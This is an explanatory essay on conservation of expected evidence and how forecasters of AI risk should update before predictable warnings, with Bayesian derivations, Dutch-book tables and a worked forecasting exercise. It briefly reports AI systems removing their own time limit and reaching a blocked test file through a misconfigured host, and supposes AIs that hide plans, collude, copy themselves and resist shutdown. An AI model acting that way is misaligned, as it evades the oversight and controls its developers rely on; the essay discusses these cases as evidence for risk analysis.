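# Conservation of expected evidence and updating before a predictable AI warning

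## Why expected future belief must equal present belief

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. When someone is about to learn something, the average of the degrees of belief she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her present degree of belief. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a close relative, the reflection principle. The theorem matters for artificial intelligence because people often name in advance the events that would make them take AI's dangers seriously, and they expect many of those events to happen.

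Suppose someone says "I will worry when an AI breaks out of its test environment" and, when a friend asks how likely that is, answers that it will probably happen within a couple of years. These two statements are hard to reconcile with being calm today. If a breakout would be a good reason to worry, and one is probably coming, she already has most of that reason now. Her calm is justified only if she doubts that a breakout is coming or that it would mean much.

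People also go wrong after the event. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander recalled what would have counted in 2010 as signs of a dangerous AI: lying to users to reach a goal, doing things its makers neither programmed nor wanted, editing its own code to gain power, and hacking its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done some version of all of these. An "AI scientist" from the Japanese startup Sakana had edited its own code to remove a time limit. OpenAI's o1 model, asked in a test to hack into a protected file, found that the testers had accidentally made the file unreachable, and got to it through a misconfigured part of the host computer. Hardly anyone was frightened, and each case had a dull explanation. Sakana's model, for example, removed the time limit because its coding tool had shown it a timeout error and asked for a fix. Alexander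 worried that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", though he could not quite call the lack of alarm a mistake.

A *warning* here means an AI incident or finding, short of catastrophe, that people treat as a sign of worse to come. It is easier to tell whether someone is reacting sensibly to a warning if we know what she was committed to before it came, which requires her to put numbers on her beliefs.

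### Credence, conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces the idea with a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will live until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Credences should obey the laws of probability, which require that no credence is negative, that a logical truth has credence 1, and that when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their individual credences.

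*Conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The definition is a fraction:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

A fair die has a 1/2 probability of landing on a high number (4, 5 or 6). Given that the number is even, the probability is 2/3, because two of the three even numbers (4 and 6) are high.

Now let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The credence in H before E comes in is the *prior*, and the credence afterwards is the *posterior*. *Updating* is the change from one to the other. The standard recipe for updating is conditionalization: on learning E and nothing more, adopt as the new credence in H the old conditional credence P(H|E). In practice that means striking out every possibility that E excludes and scaling up the rest, in proportion, until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' rule gives the resulting number:

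P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) has a small example that will do for the whole argument. At a certain university 35% of students take a philosophy class at some point, 20% of all students have high grades, and 25% of the philosophy students do. How likely is it that a student with high grades takes philosophy? The prior is 0.35, and Bayes' rule gives 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.20, or about 0.44. The same thing is easier to see with heads to count. Let there be 400 students:

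| | Take philosophy | Do not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Other grades | 105 | 215 | 320 |
| All | 140 | 260 | 400 |

Of the 80 students with high grades, 35 take philosophy, which is about 0.44, as before. Of the other 320, 105 do, or about 0.33. So if someone is about to look up a student's grades, her credence that the student takes philosophy will either rise from 0.35 to about 0.44 or fall to about 0.33.

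### The theorem

The derivation takes two lines. Either E is true or it is not, and never both, so the probability of H splits into two parts that add up:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)

where ¬E means "not E". By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) is the same as P(H|E) × P(E), and likewise for ¬E. Substituting gives

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|¬E)P(¬E)

The left side is the prior. The right side is the sum of the two possible posteriors, each multiplied by its probability. For the students, the right side is 0.4375 × 0.2 plus 0.328 × 0.8, which equals her prior of 0.35. In the table, the 140 philosophy students are the sum of the 35 and the 105.

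With probability 0.2 her credence rises by 8.75 percentage points, and with probability 0.8 it falls by about 2.2. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel, so her expected credence equals her present one even though she can predict, at four to one, that her credence is about to go down. In a more extreme case, someone is 99% sure that her train leaves at nine and is about to check the timetable. She should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise slightly, because the 1% chance of a very large fall offsets the likely rise.

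The expected change in a belief must be zero, but the direction of the change can be predictable, as the train traveller example shows. Writers on the subject often get this slightly wrong. *Martingale Score* (2025), which uses the theorem to test how language models revise their beliefs, correctly defines the property as an expected change of zero, but goes too far in adding that the direction should not be predictable from the prior.

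A second consequence is that if learning E would raise the credence in H, learning that E is absent must lower it, though perhaps by very little. This is because the present credence is a weighted average of the two possible later credences, so it lies between them. Someone who would become more worried on seeing an AI deceive its testers must therefore become at least slightly less worried after each careful test in which it does not.

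The same reasoning applies when there are many possible observations, exactly one of which will occur; the sum simply has more terms. This general result follows from the law of total expectation. By this law, averaging any quantity's conditional expectations over everything one might learn gives the expectation one had at the start. Here the quantity equals 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false, so its expected value is P(H), and its expected value given some evidence is the posterior.

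The equation also holds again at every later step. Write c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on for someone's credences in H after successive pieces of evidence. At each stage the expected value of the next credence, given everything learned so far, is the present one:

E[cₙ₊₁ | evidence up to n] = cₙ

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. A standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, since her expected fortune after the next round equals her current one. The same equality holds over many steps, so an ideal reasoner's credence today equals her expected credence in ten years. A person who expects each of the next five AI models to make her a little more worried on average therefore has the same problem as one who expects a single large increase in worry.

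Every term in the equation is a credence that the person has *today*, so the equation constrains her future beliefs only under certain conditions. P(H|E) is her current credence in H on the supposition that E is true. It becomes tomorrow's credence only if she conditionalizes and learns only whether E is true. For anyone who meets those conditions, an expected shift in credence is a sign that something is wrong with their present beliefs. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) applies this point to statistics. An analyst's model and prior already determine which data she expects. If thinking about those expected data gives her reason to adjust the prior, her model was faulty or incomplete from the start, and she should repair it before any data arrive.

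### Van Fraassen, Yudkowsky and the witch trials

Philosophers met the idea as a rule about trusting oneself. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*, that a person's present credence should match the credence she expects to have later. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is the credence now and Cr₁ the credence at some later time. In words: supposing that I will later believe A to degree r, I should believe it to degree r. Someone certain that she will be at 0.7 next year should be at 0.7 already. If she thinks it equally likely that she will be at 0.7 or at 0.1, she should be at 0.4. Van Fraassen was not alone in this; *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* traces the equality of prior and expected posterior through Wolfgang Spohn in 1978 and Michael Goldstein in 1983 as well.

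Van Fraassen's reflection principle is broader than the theorem because it covers future credences however they arise, including through drugs or forgetting, and not only those that come from conditionalizing. Philosophers soon found cases in which obeying it would be foolish. Briggs proves a restricted version for a person who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence.

The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the earliest to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The mathematics was not new, and Luke Muehlhauser's survey *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia* lists the post among those covering material found in any textbook on Bayesian probability. Yudkowsky added the name and a memorable example of reasoning that violates the rule, taken from the *Cautio Criminalis*, an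 attack on witch trials that the German Jesuit Friedrich von Spee published anonymously in 1631.

Spee complained that the accused, whom he calls Gaia in the English text at Sacred Texts, could not produce any evidence in her own favour. If she had led a bad life, that counted against her, on the grounds that one kind of wickedness makes another likely. A good life also counted against her, on the grounds that witches hide behind a show of virtue. According to the summary in German History in Documents and Images, Spee also charged that either a confession or a denial was enough to condemn her at trial.

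Suppose the judge's credence that Gaia is a witch is 0.3, and would rise to 0.5 if he heard that she had led a bad life and to 0.4 if he heard that she had led a good one. Whatever the probability of each answer, his expected future credence is between 0.4 and 0.5, when it should equal his present credence of 0.3. Either his credence was really 0.4 or more all along, and he had largely made up his mind before asking, or he is misreading at least one of the answers. Arguments about AI can make the same mistake. If an AI's misbehaviour in a test is evidence that it is dangerous, its good behaviour cannot also be evidence of danger on the ground that a dangerous AI would behave well to avoid detection. The possibility of hiding makes good behaviour weak evidence of safety, but it cannot make both results evidence of danger. Likewise, finding a fault cannot be evidence that the safeguards are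 working if finding no faults would also have been evidence that they are.

### The betting argument

A sceptic might accept the algebra and still ask why she should plan her beliefs to fit it. The usual answer is an argument about bets. If someone's credence in a claim is 0.5, she should consider 50 dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true, and be willing to buy or sell at that price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller used a Dutch book with bets made at different times to defend conditionalization, and van Fraassen built a similar one to defend reflection.

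This example uses the numbers from a case in William Talbott's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, with the stakes multiplied by a hundred and a story added. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will break out of a certain laboratory's tests this year. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that an inquiry will later find misalignment in the laboratory's systems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. Her credence that both will happen is 10%, so her conditional credence in such a finding, given a break-out, is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%. But she knows that if a break-out happens, the shock will raise her credence in the finding to 60%.

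A bookmaker who also knows this offers her two bets now. In the first, she pays 2 dollars for a ticket worth 10 dollars if there is a break-out, which is fair at 20%. In the second, she sells him, for 50 dollars, a ticket worth 100 dollars if the inquiry finds misalignment, but the sale is cancelled if there is no break-out. This is fair at her conditional credence of 50%. If the break-out happens, he offers to sell the same ticket back to her for 60 dollars, which she then also considers fair.

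| Anna's gain or loss | No break-out | Break-out, misalignment found | Break-out, none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-out ticket, bought for $2 | −$2 | +$8 | +$8 |
| Misalignment ticket, sold now for $50 | off | −$50 | +$50 |
| Same ticket, bought later for $60 | not offered | +$40 | −$60 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The loss comes from the bets in the second and third rows. After a break-out, Anna buys back for 60 dollars the misalignment ticket she sold for 50, so she is down 10 dollars whatever the inquiry finds. The small bet in the first row only spreads that loss evenly over all the outcomes. If she had planned to end up below 50%, say at 40%, the bookmaker would have kept the first bet and reversed the other two, selling her the ticket for 50 dollars and buying it back for 40.

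The 2 dollars are no accident. If there is no break-out, Anna will conditionalize properly and go to 12.5%. Her expected posterior is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 plus 0.8 × 0.125, which is 22%, against a prior of 20%. Two points of difference on a 100-dollar ticket make two dollars. In Briggs's general form the sure loss per dollar of stake is d(r − n), where d is the probability of the evidence, r the planned posterior and n the conditional credence, and when the person misjudges only one outcome this is exactly the gap between expected posterior and prior. Anyone whose expected posterior differs from her prior must be planning to depart from her conditional credences somewhere, since otherwise the theorem would have made the two equal. That departure is all the bookmaker needs. (The reverse does not hold. Two departures can cancel in the average, and he can still exploit either one.)

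The argument is weak as a prediction that Anna will lose money, because she can decline to bet or may never meet such a bookmaker. The longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives an objection from Alan Hájek that if the sides of the bets are swapped, the same faulty credences guarantee her a profit. The argument works better as a way to show that Anna's own valuations disagree. Today, supposing a break-out, she prices the ticket at 50 dollars, but she knows that if the break-out happens and she learns nothing else, she will price it at 60.

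David Christensen has replied that this is no worse than two people disagreeing, since nobody has to agree with their past self. Briggs answers that planning and inference need more agreement between a person's earlier and later selves than between strangers. That seems right for Anna, who is making the plan and can see the clash in it now. The case for reflection is weaker. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016) describes how some philosophers found the reflection principle so implausible that they concluded all such arguments about bets over time must be flawed. Briggs keeps the argument for conditionalization but holds that the one for reflection reveals only self-doubt. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew also defend conditionalization without relying on bets, by arguing from the accuracy of credences.

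### Expected warnings

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI risk in a 2023 essay, after noticing that he and others had become more worried when they saw AI systems of roughly the kind they had predicted. He had earlier estimated a 5% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once he saw such systems. He expected to be much more worried than that, so he concluded that his 5% estimate had been too low.

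The person who will worry when an AI breaks out of its tests can do the same calculation. Say she thinks a break-out is 80% likely, and would put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 30% if one happened and 5% if not. Her credence today should be 0.8 × 0.3 plus 0.2 × 0.05, or 25%. If she has been telling people 5%, she has been reporting what she would believe if there were no break-out, which is the less likely case. When the break-out comes, her credence should rise only from 25% to 30%.

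A warning can matter apart from its weight as evidence. A break-out that everybody foresaw may leave careful people's credences roughly unchanged and still lead a committee to hold hearings or a company to pay for better containment, because people act together more readily on an event they have all just seen. A legislator who votes for a safety bill only after the incident she predicted has not necessarily made a mistake about probabilities.

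## How far a predicted warning can move a belief

Someone who thinks a break-out is 80% likely can work out today the most it could do to her opinion, without knowing what the break-out will look like. Let H be the hypothesis that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, and W the warning she expects. P(H|W) is P(H and W) / P(W), and H and W together cannot be more probable than H alone, so

P(H|W) ≤ P(H) / P(W)

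Suppose her prior probability of catastrophe is 10%. If she gives the warning a probability of 90%, it can raise her credence to at most 0.1 / 0.9, or 11.1%. If she gives it 50%, the maximum is 20%, and if she gives it 10%, the maximum is 100%. For example, suppose ten of a hundred equally likely futures end in catastrophe. If the warning comes in ninety of the hundred, at most ten of those ninety end in catastrophe, or one in nine.

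Her posterior reaches the ceiling, P(H)/P(W), only if H guarantees W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives this ratio as the exact posterior in that case. If some catastrophes would arrive without the warning, her posterior is lower.

Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on the prior: P(H) must be at least P(W) × P(H|W). Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the risk below one in a thousand because nobody has made the case in a journal like *Nature*. If she thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years, and it would raise her credence above 1%, her credence should already be above one in a thousand.

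### The 1/x rule

Carlsmith also gives a more general limit, which applies whether or not a specific warning is predicted. A person should think there is at most a 1/x chance that her credence in a claim will ever grow x-fold. That means at most a 50% chance that it will ever double and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold.

To prove the bound for a fixed future date, let p be her present credence and q the probability that her credence on that date will be at least x times p. Her credence will be at least xp with probability q and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least q × xp. But that expected value has to equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. This is a case of Markov's inequality, a standard result about quantities that cannot be negative.

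The fixed-date argument doesn't directly limit the chance that she ever reaches a given credence, because she might reach 20% in March and be back at 5% by December. Jean Ville proved the stronger result in 1939, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once. The proof in *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, uses a stopping rule. Suppose she stops following the news as soon as her credence first reaches xp, and keeps whatever credence she then has. Each expected change is zero before she stops, and her credence doesn't change afterwards, so her expected credence at any deadline is still p. If she reaches xp at any time before the deadline, her credence will still be xp or higher when it arrives. The fixed-date argument therefore applies to any deadline, however late.

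The rule is most restrictive for people with very low credences. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of AI doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever reaching 0.2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If they also thought GPT-6 (a future model when Carlsmith wrote in 2023) would more likely than not be very impressive, then seeing that it was should not raise their credence above 0.00004%. Many people who call the risk negligible would probably update more than that. Thorstad later called the figure too generous, but he also doubted that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense at present. That doubt is a better defence for a sceptic than a tiny estimate, because the rule applies only to people who assign a probability.

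The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone with a 99.99% credence in doom has a 0.01% credence in survival. For her credence in doom to fall to 99%, her credence in survival would have to rise a hundredfold, to 1%, so she should think there is at most a 1% chance that this will ever happen.

No matching rule limits how often a small credence may shrink. Someone at 10% can consistently expect a 60% chance of halving to 5%, so long as the other 40% takes her to 17.5%. To limit a fall, we apply the rule to the opposite claim, as with survival above. Her credence that there will be no catastrophe would have to rise from 90% to 95%. That is growth by a factor of only 1.06, so the rule allows it a probability of nearly 95%. A person with a low estimate may therefore be almost sure that she will end up less worried, but not that she will end up much more worried.

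The rule also limits how likely repeated swings in a belief can be. Suppose someone expects her worry to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times over the next year, depending on what she has been reading. If she follows the rule, each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of all ten round trips is below half a percent. Carlsmith reports that his own worry goes up and down in a similar way, and he is unsure how much people can learn from the ideal theory when they can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once.

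These limits apply to what someone may expect in advance, and she should not use them to hold her credence down after the fact. If she was at 1% and now finds 20% convincing, either something happened that she thought very unlikely or the 1% was a bad estimate. In the second case, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and updating.

### One warning in numbers

The ceiling depends only on the prior and the probability of the warning. To find her belief after the warning, we also need the probability of the warning if H is true and its probability if H is false. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. To get the odds after the evidence, we multiply the odds before it by the likelihood ratio.

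Let the prior be 10% again. Suppose the warning has a 95% chance of coming if a catastrophe lies ahead, and an 85% chance if none does. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 765 | 860 |
| No warning | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the warning comes, her credence rises to 95/860, or 11.0%. If it does not come, her credence falls to 5/140, or 3.6%. The weighted average, 0.86 × 11.0% plus 0.14 × 3.6%, is 10%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

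Calculating with odds gives the same answers. She starts at 1 to 9. The warning multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which barely changes them. Its absence multiplies them by 0.05/0.15, which cuts them to a third.

### The warning that fails to come

So the warning raises her credence by about one percentage point and its absence lowers it by more than six, even though newspapers may cover the warning for a month and won't report its absence. As with the traveller checking the timetable, the less likely result changes her belief more. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* calls such a result "a huge blow" to one's confidence.

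People overlook the absence of a warning partly because it usually has no date. Suppose the warning in the example could come at any time in the next five years, with the same chance each year until it comes. For the five-year chance to be 95% if a catastrophe lies ahead and 85% if not, the yearly chance has to be about 45% in the first case and 32% in the second. Each quiet year then lowers her credence a little, from 10% to 8.2%, then 6.7%, 5.4%, 4.4% and finally 3.6%. No single event marks the warning's absence, so someone who updates only on events will miss the whole fall. If she then updates on the warnings that do come, her worry will gradually rise for no good reason.

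Psychological evidence suggests a further bias in the same direction. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a simple guessing task with two equally likely possibilities and a signal, of varying strength, that favoured one of them. People moved too far when the signal should have taken them from 50% to less than 60%, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. They moved too little when it should have taken them to two thirds or more. The warning in our example is a weak signal by this standard, since it should take someone from 50% to 53%. Its absence should make the same person 75% sure that there will be no catastrophe, which is well inside the range where people moved too little.

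The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data would put her at 11.6% after the warning and 4.1% without it, for an average of 10.5%. Half a point is small, but it could add up over a long series of incidents. The laboratory task was abstract and the stakes were low, so it may not tell us much about beliefs people care about, but the researchers found a similar pattern in sports betting and S&P 500 options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off and news was weak, and too little near the end.

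In the example, the amount she can learn from a quiet period depends heavily on the 95%. If we lower it to 90% and leave the 85% alone, the absence of the warning lowers her belief only to 6.9%, not 3.6%. If both figures are 85%, her belief doesn't change. Few people could say whether a given incident is 90% or 95% likely if AI is dangerous, so nobody should put much trust in the 3.6%, though the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

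The absence of an event is also weak evidence when the event was unlikely on every theory. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses whether sending new weapons to Ukraine might provoke a nuclear strike. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of provoking a strike, another gives it no chance, and we start with even odds. After three new weapons and no strike, our credence in the 2% theory should fall only to 48.5%. In AI, a lack of small incidents is good evidence against a theory on which they should be common, but weak evidence against a theory on which systems behave well until they are powerful enough to stop pretending. However, someone who holds that theory cannot treat small incidents as strong support for it when they do occur.

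Carlsmith remembers hearing a worried colleague say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. This breaks the same rule that the judge in the witch trial broke. A person can reasonably be very worried both before and after a quiet period. With the likelihoods in the example, someone who starts at 90% will still be at 75% if the warning never comes.

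### Who expected it?

Suppose the warning still has a 95% chance of coming if a catastrophe lies ahead, but now only a 20% chance if none does. Out of 1,000 futures, it comes in 95 of the 100 catastrophic ones and 180 of the other 900. If it comes, her credence rises from 10% to 95/275, or about 34.5%. If it doesn't, her credence falls to 0.7%.

People who believe in the danger predict the warning with the same confidence in both versions, so "they have been predicting this for years" is a poor reason to dismiss the warning when it happens. The first warning was weak evidence because it was also likely if the risk is low.

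Suppose Ada and Ben both accept the figures of 95% and 20% but start from different priors. Ada's prior is 90%, so she expects the warning with a probability of 87.5%. Ben's is 10%, so he gives it 27.5%. When the warning comes, it multiplies the odds of both by 4.75, which moves Ada from 90% to 97.7% and Ben from 10% to 34.5%. Ada can truthfully say that she expected the warning. Ben would be wrong to borrow her expectation and conclude that he had already accounted for it, because he thought the warning probably wouldn't happen.

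If Ben wants to stay calm, he has to say that the warning was likely even if AI is fairly safe. That is often reasonable. When Sakana's coding system removed its own time limit after being shown a timeout error, it did what a harmless but clumsy program might also do. Such events should be common whether or not AI is fairly safe, so they are weak evidence no matter who predicted them. A case in which a system hid a plan from its developers for months would be harder to explain this way. Ben would need to have thought before it happened that it was likely even if AI is fairly safe, not just find it unremarkable afterwards.

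It would be just as wrong to go by surprise alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that improbable evidence is not in general stronger evidence. It is stronger when we compare two pieces of evidence that the hypothesis makes equally likely. If every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, the chest pain would be the better sign of one, because fewer people have it for other reasons. An event that is equally improbable whether or not AI is dangerous has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should move nobody, however strange it looks. (Unexpected details of an expected event are another matter, since they can carry evidence of their own.)

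### A "scary smart" GPT-6

Carlsmith uses a similar case to show how people end up with inconsistent probabilities. Someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She will put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it is not. Her probability of doom today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She should expect an 80% chance that it will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32.

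But suppose she says 10% today. Since she thinks the warning is 80% likely, it can raise her probability to at most 12.5%, yet she has just told us that she would be at 50%. Changing what she would think if GPT-6 turned out to be unimpressive can't make these figures consistent. The scary-smart case alone contributes 40 points to her average, so the unimpressive case would have to contribute minus 30 to bring the average down to 10%, which would require a probability of minus 150%.

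Like the person waiting for a break-out, she has reported the credence she would have if the warning never came, probably because GPT-6 was a long way off and she did not feel frightened. If her credence were 10% both today and in that world, it would also have to be 10% in the world where GPT-6 is scary-smart, so the model's abilities would make no difference to it.

Breaking the question into parts may not fix this. Carlsmith imagines her trying it from a distance and guessing 20% if GPT-6 is scary-smart and 10% otherwise, which averages to 18% once she weights the two cases. Her arithmetic is now correct, but the 20% is also a guess made from a distance, and she will still go to 50% when she meets the model. The check works only if she asks what she would actually think once she meets the model.

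Once she sees the conflict, she can raise today's 10%, lower the later 50% to 12.5% or less, or decide that a scary-smart model is much less likely than she said. If she keeps both the 10% and the 50%, she can give such a model a probability of at most 20%, and can go as high as 20% only if she would be certain of safety without it. The mathematics does not determine which number she should change. Carlsmith thought his own error was usually in the earlier, lower estimate, because he trusted his later self to know more.

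### Several warnings

People who worry about AI usually expect a series of incidents. The ceiling applies to a series as well as to a single incident, because we can let W stand for the whole series. Someone who starts at 10% and is 90% sure that all five incidents on her list will happen can be at most at 11.1% once all five have happened.

If she is less sure that the whole series will happen, the incidents can together move her belief a long way, provided they are independent. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, illustrates this with two boxes that start out equally credible. A white ball is thirteen times as likely to come from the first box as from the other. If we draw a white ball, put it back, shake the box and draw white again, the first box becomes 169 times as credible as the other. The ratios multiply because, once we know which box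 we have, the first draw doesn't help us predict the second.

AI incidents are often not like that. Several of them may come from the same flaw in how a company trains its models, and once we know about the flaw we should expect all of them. Suppose this flaw has a 90% chance of existing if a catastrophe lies ahead and a 20% chance if not. When it exists, each of three kinds of incident has a 90% chance of occurring, and when it does not, each has a 10% chance. Compare this with three incidents that are individually just as strong as evidence but have unrelated causes. From a prior of 10%, her credence goes as follows:

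| Incidents so far | Unrelated causes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 52% | 32% |
| 3 | 78% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, the first incident accounts for nearly all of the increase in her belief. Later incidents of the same origin only make her surer that the flaw exists, and even certainty about that would raise her belief no higher than 33.3%.

*Emergent misalignment* is a real example of one cause producing many symptoms. A language model that developers train further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the extra training changed the models' internal activity in similar ways on the training and test questions. That is roughly what we would expect if the bad answers have a common source. A tester who collects twenty of them from such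 a model does not have twenty independent warnings. The effect is also less solid than it first seemed, because *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced it but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Further training had seemed to reverse the damage quickly, but this was largely due to differences in the length of the answers. It may therefore take a lot of research to find out how many independent warnings one has.

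People tend to get this wrong even when the common source is easier to see. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes *correlation neglect*, in which people treat reports from several others as independent when they all come from the same source, such as ten alarming articles about one laboratory's report. People can also make the opposite error. Augenblick and colleagues found that people shown several independent signals gave too little weight to how many there were.

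Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* shows, however, that more diverse evidence sometimes supports a hypothesis less than more uniform evidence would, other things being equal. Connected evidence can be stronger when the connection is itself a sign that the hypothesis is true. Suppose two AI agents, if they are colluding, always misbehave on the same days, with a 50% chance on any given day. If they are not colluding, each has an independent 25% chance of misbehaving. Seeing one of them misbehave doubles the odds of collusion. Seeing both misbehave on the same day multiplies the odds by eight, whereas two independent signs of the same strength would multiply them by four.

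## Writing forecasts for the warning before it comes

It is easy to invent numbers that fit together. To find out whether her own do, a person has to write them down while the warning still lies ahead, because afterwards she will struggle to recall how likely it once seemed. The exercise goes in this order:

1. State the hypothesis H, with a date by which it will have come true or not.
2. Define the warning W, again with a date, and with a test that an outsider could apply without knowing her opinions.
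3. Write down P(W), P(H|W) and P(H|¬W).
4. Compute the P(H) that these imply: P(W) × P(H|W) + P(¬W) × P(H|¬W).
5. Compare it with a P(H) that she stated separately, preferably on another day.
6. If the two differ, decide which number gives way, and keep a dated copy of the result.

She states two *conditional forecasts* in advance, P(H|W) for her credence in H if the warning comes and P(H|¬W) for her credence in H if it does not.

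### One set of answers and its repair

Last month Clara gave a 5% chance that misaligned AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. As a warning, she chose a report from an independent evaluator, by the end of 2030, that an AI system copied itself onto computers its developer did not control and kept running for a week after the developer tried to shut it down. She thinks such a report is 40% likely. She would raise her estimate to 20% if it appeared by then and lower it to 4% if it did not. These answers imply a current estimate of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4%, or 10.4%, about twice the 5% she gave last month.

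With a prior of 5% and a warning she thinks is 40% likely, she can be at 12.5% at most after the warning, so at least one of 5%, 40% and 20% has to change. She starts with the 40%. She had been thinking about whether AI systems will be *able* to do this, but her test also requires that one does it, that an evaluator finds out and that the evaluator publishes. She lowers the figure to 25%. Then she imagines reading the report in 2029, including the dull parts, such as the developer's statement that it has fixed the problem. She still thinks she would be at 20%, and that this would be justified. She also reconsiders the 4% and keeps it.

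The implied credence is now 8%. Before accepting it, she converts her answers into counts. Out of 1,000 futures, 80 end in catastrophe, and the warning comes in 50 of those and in 200 of the other 920. So the warning has a 62.5% chance of coming if a catastrophe lies ahead and about a 22% chance if not. This implies that in three of every eight futures with a catastrophe, the warning would not have come by 2030. She finds that believable, since seventy years of the century would remain. The only number left to revise is the 5%, which she had stated without thinking about any particular event.

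She could also have kept the 5% and cut the 20% to 8%, and the arithmetic would have worked just as well. But then she would have to believe that such a report should raise her estimate only from 5% to 8%, and she doesn't. She should avoid lowering every number a little until the total is right, because then she never learns which belief was wrong.

### Posteriors first or likelihoods first

Clara wrote her posteriors directly. She could instead have written a prior and the two likelihoods and calculated the posteriors with Bayes' rule, but numbers obtained that way always fit together, so they can't reveal a mistake. Starting from her old 5% and likelihoods of 62.5% and 22%, she would have got 13% with the warning and 2.5% without it, and she would have had no hint that she would really be at 20% after the warning.

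Estimating likelihoods makes her consider how often the warning would come if AI is fairly safe, which people easily skip. Two people with very different priors can also agree on the likelihoods. But it is strange to imagine a catastrophe in 2090 and then estimate how likely a certain report was in 2030. A posterior is easier to imagine, and it is what she wants to know. Clara's approach of estimating posteriors first and using likelihoods as a check seems the best compromise.

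The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for posteriors when it brought AI sceptics and worried experts together in 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) point out that people can read such a question in two ways. Suppose the warning is a new law on AI. The law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also show that AI had become alarming enough to frighten legislators. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to a forecast that accounts for everything the event would reveal, and most participants seem to have answered that way.

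The researchers asked for P(H), P(W) and P(H|W), and calculated P(H|¬W) from them. An answer was incoherent if the calculated figure was impossible, for example below zero. After people had a chance to revise, 6 of 647 sets were still incoherent. The researchers dropped these, along with seven that implied exactly 0% or 100%. This test is weaker than Clara's, because someone at 6% who shared her 25% and 20% would pass with an implied 1.3% if no warning came, whether or not they believed the 1.3%. Asking for the fourth number takes a minute and catches much more incoherence.

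A person's estimate of P(H) can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when the question came with example odds of other unlikely events. Someone with a very small credence should therefore try stating it in several forms before using it to check anything else.

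### Warnings too vague and too narrow

Suppose Clara had defined her warning as "something scary happens". She might call that 90% likely, thinking of any alarming headline, and say her credence would then be 50%, thinking of an AI that takes over a power grid. Together, those numbers imply that her credence today should be at least 45%. Changing either number wouldn't fix the problem, because the two estimates are about different events. The vague definition would also let her decide whether an alarming headline counts based on her mood when it appears.

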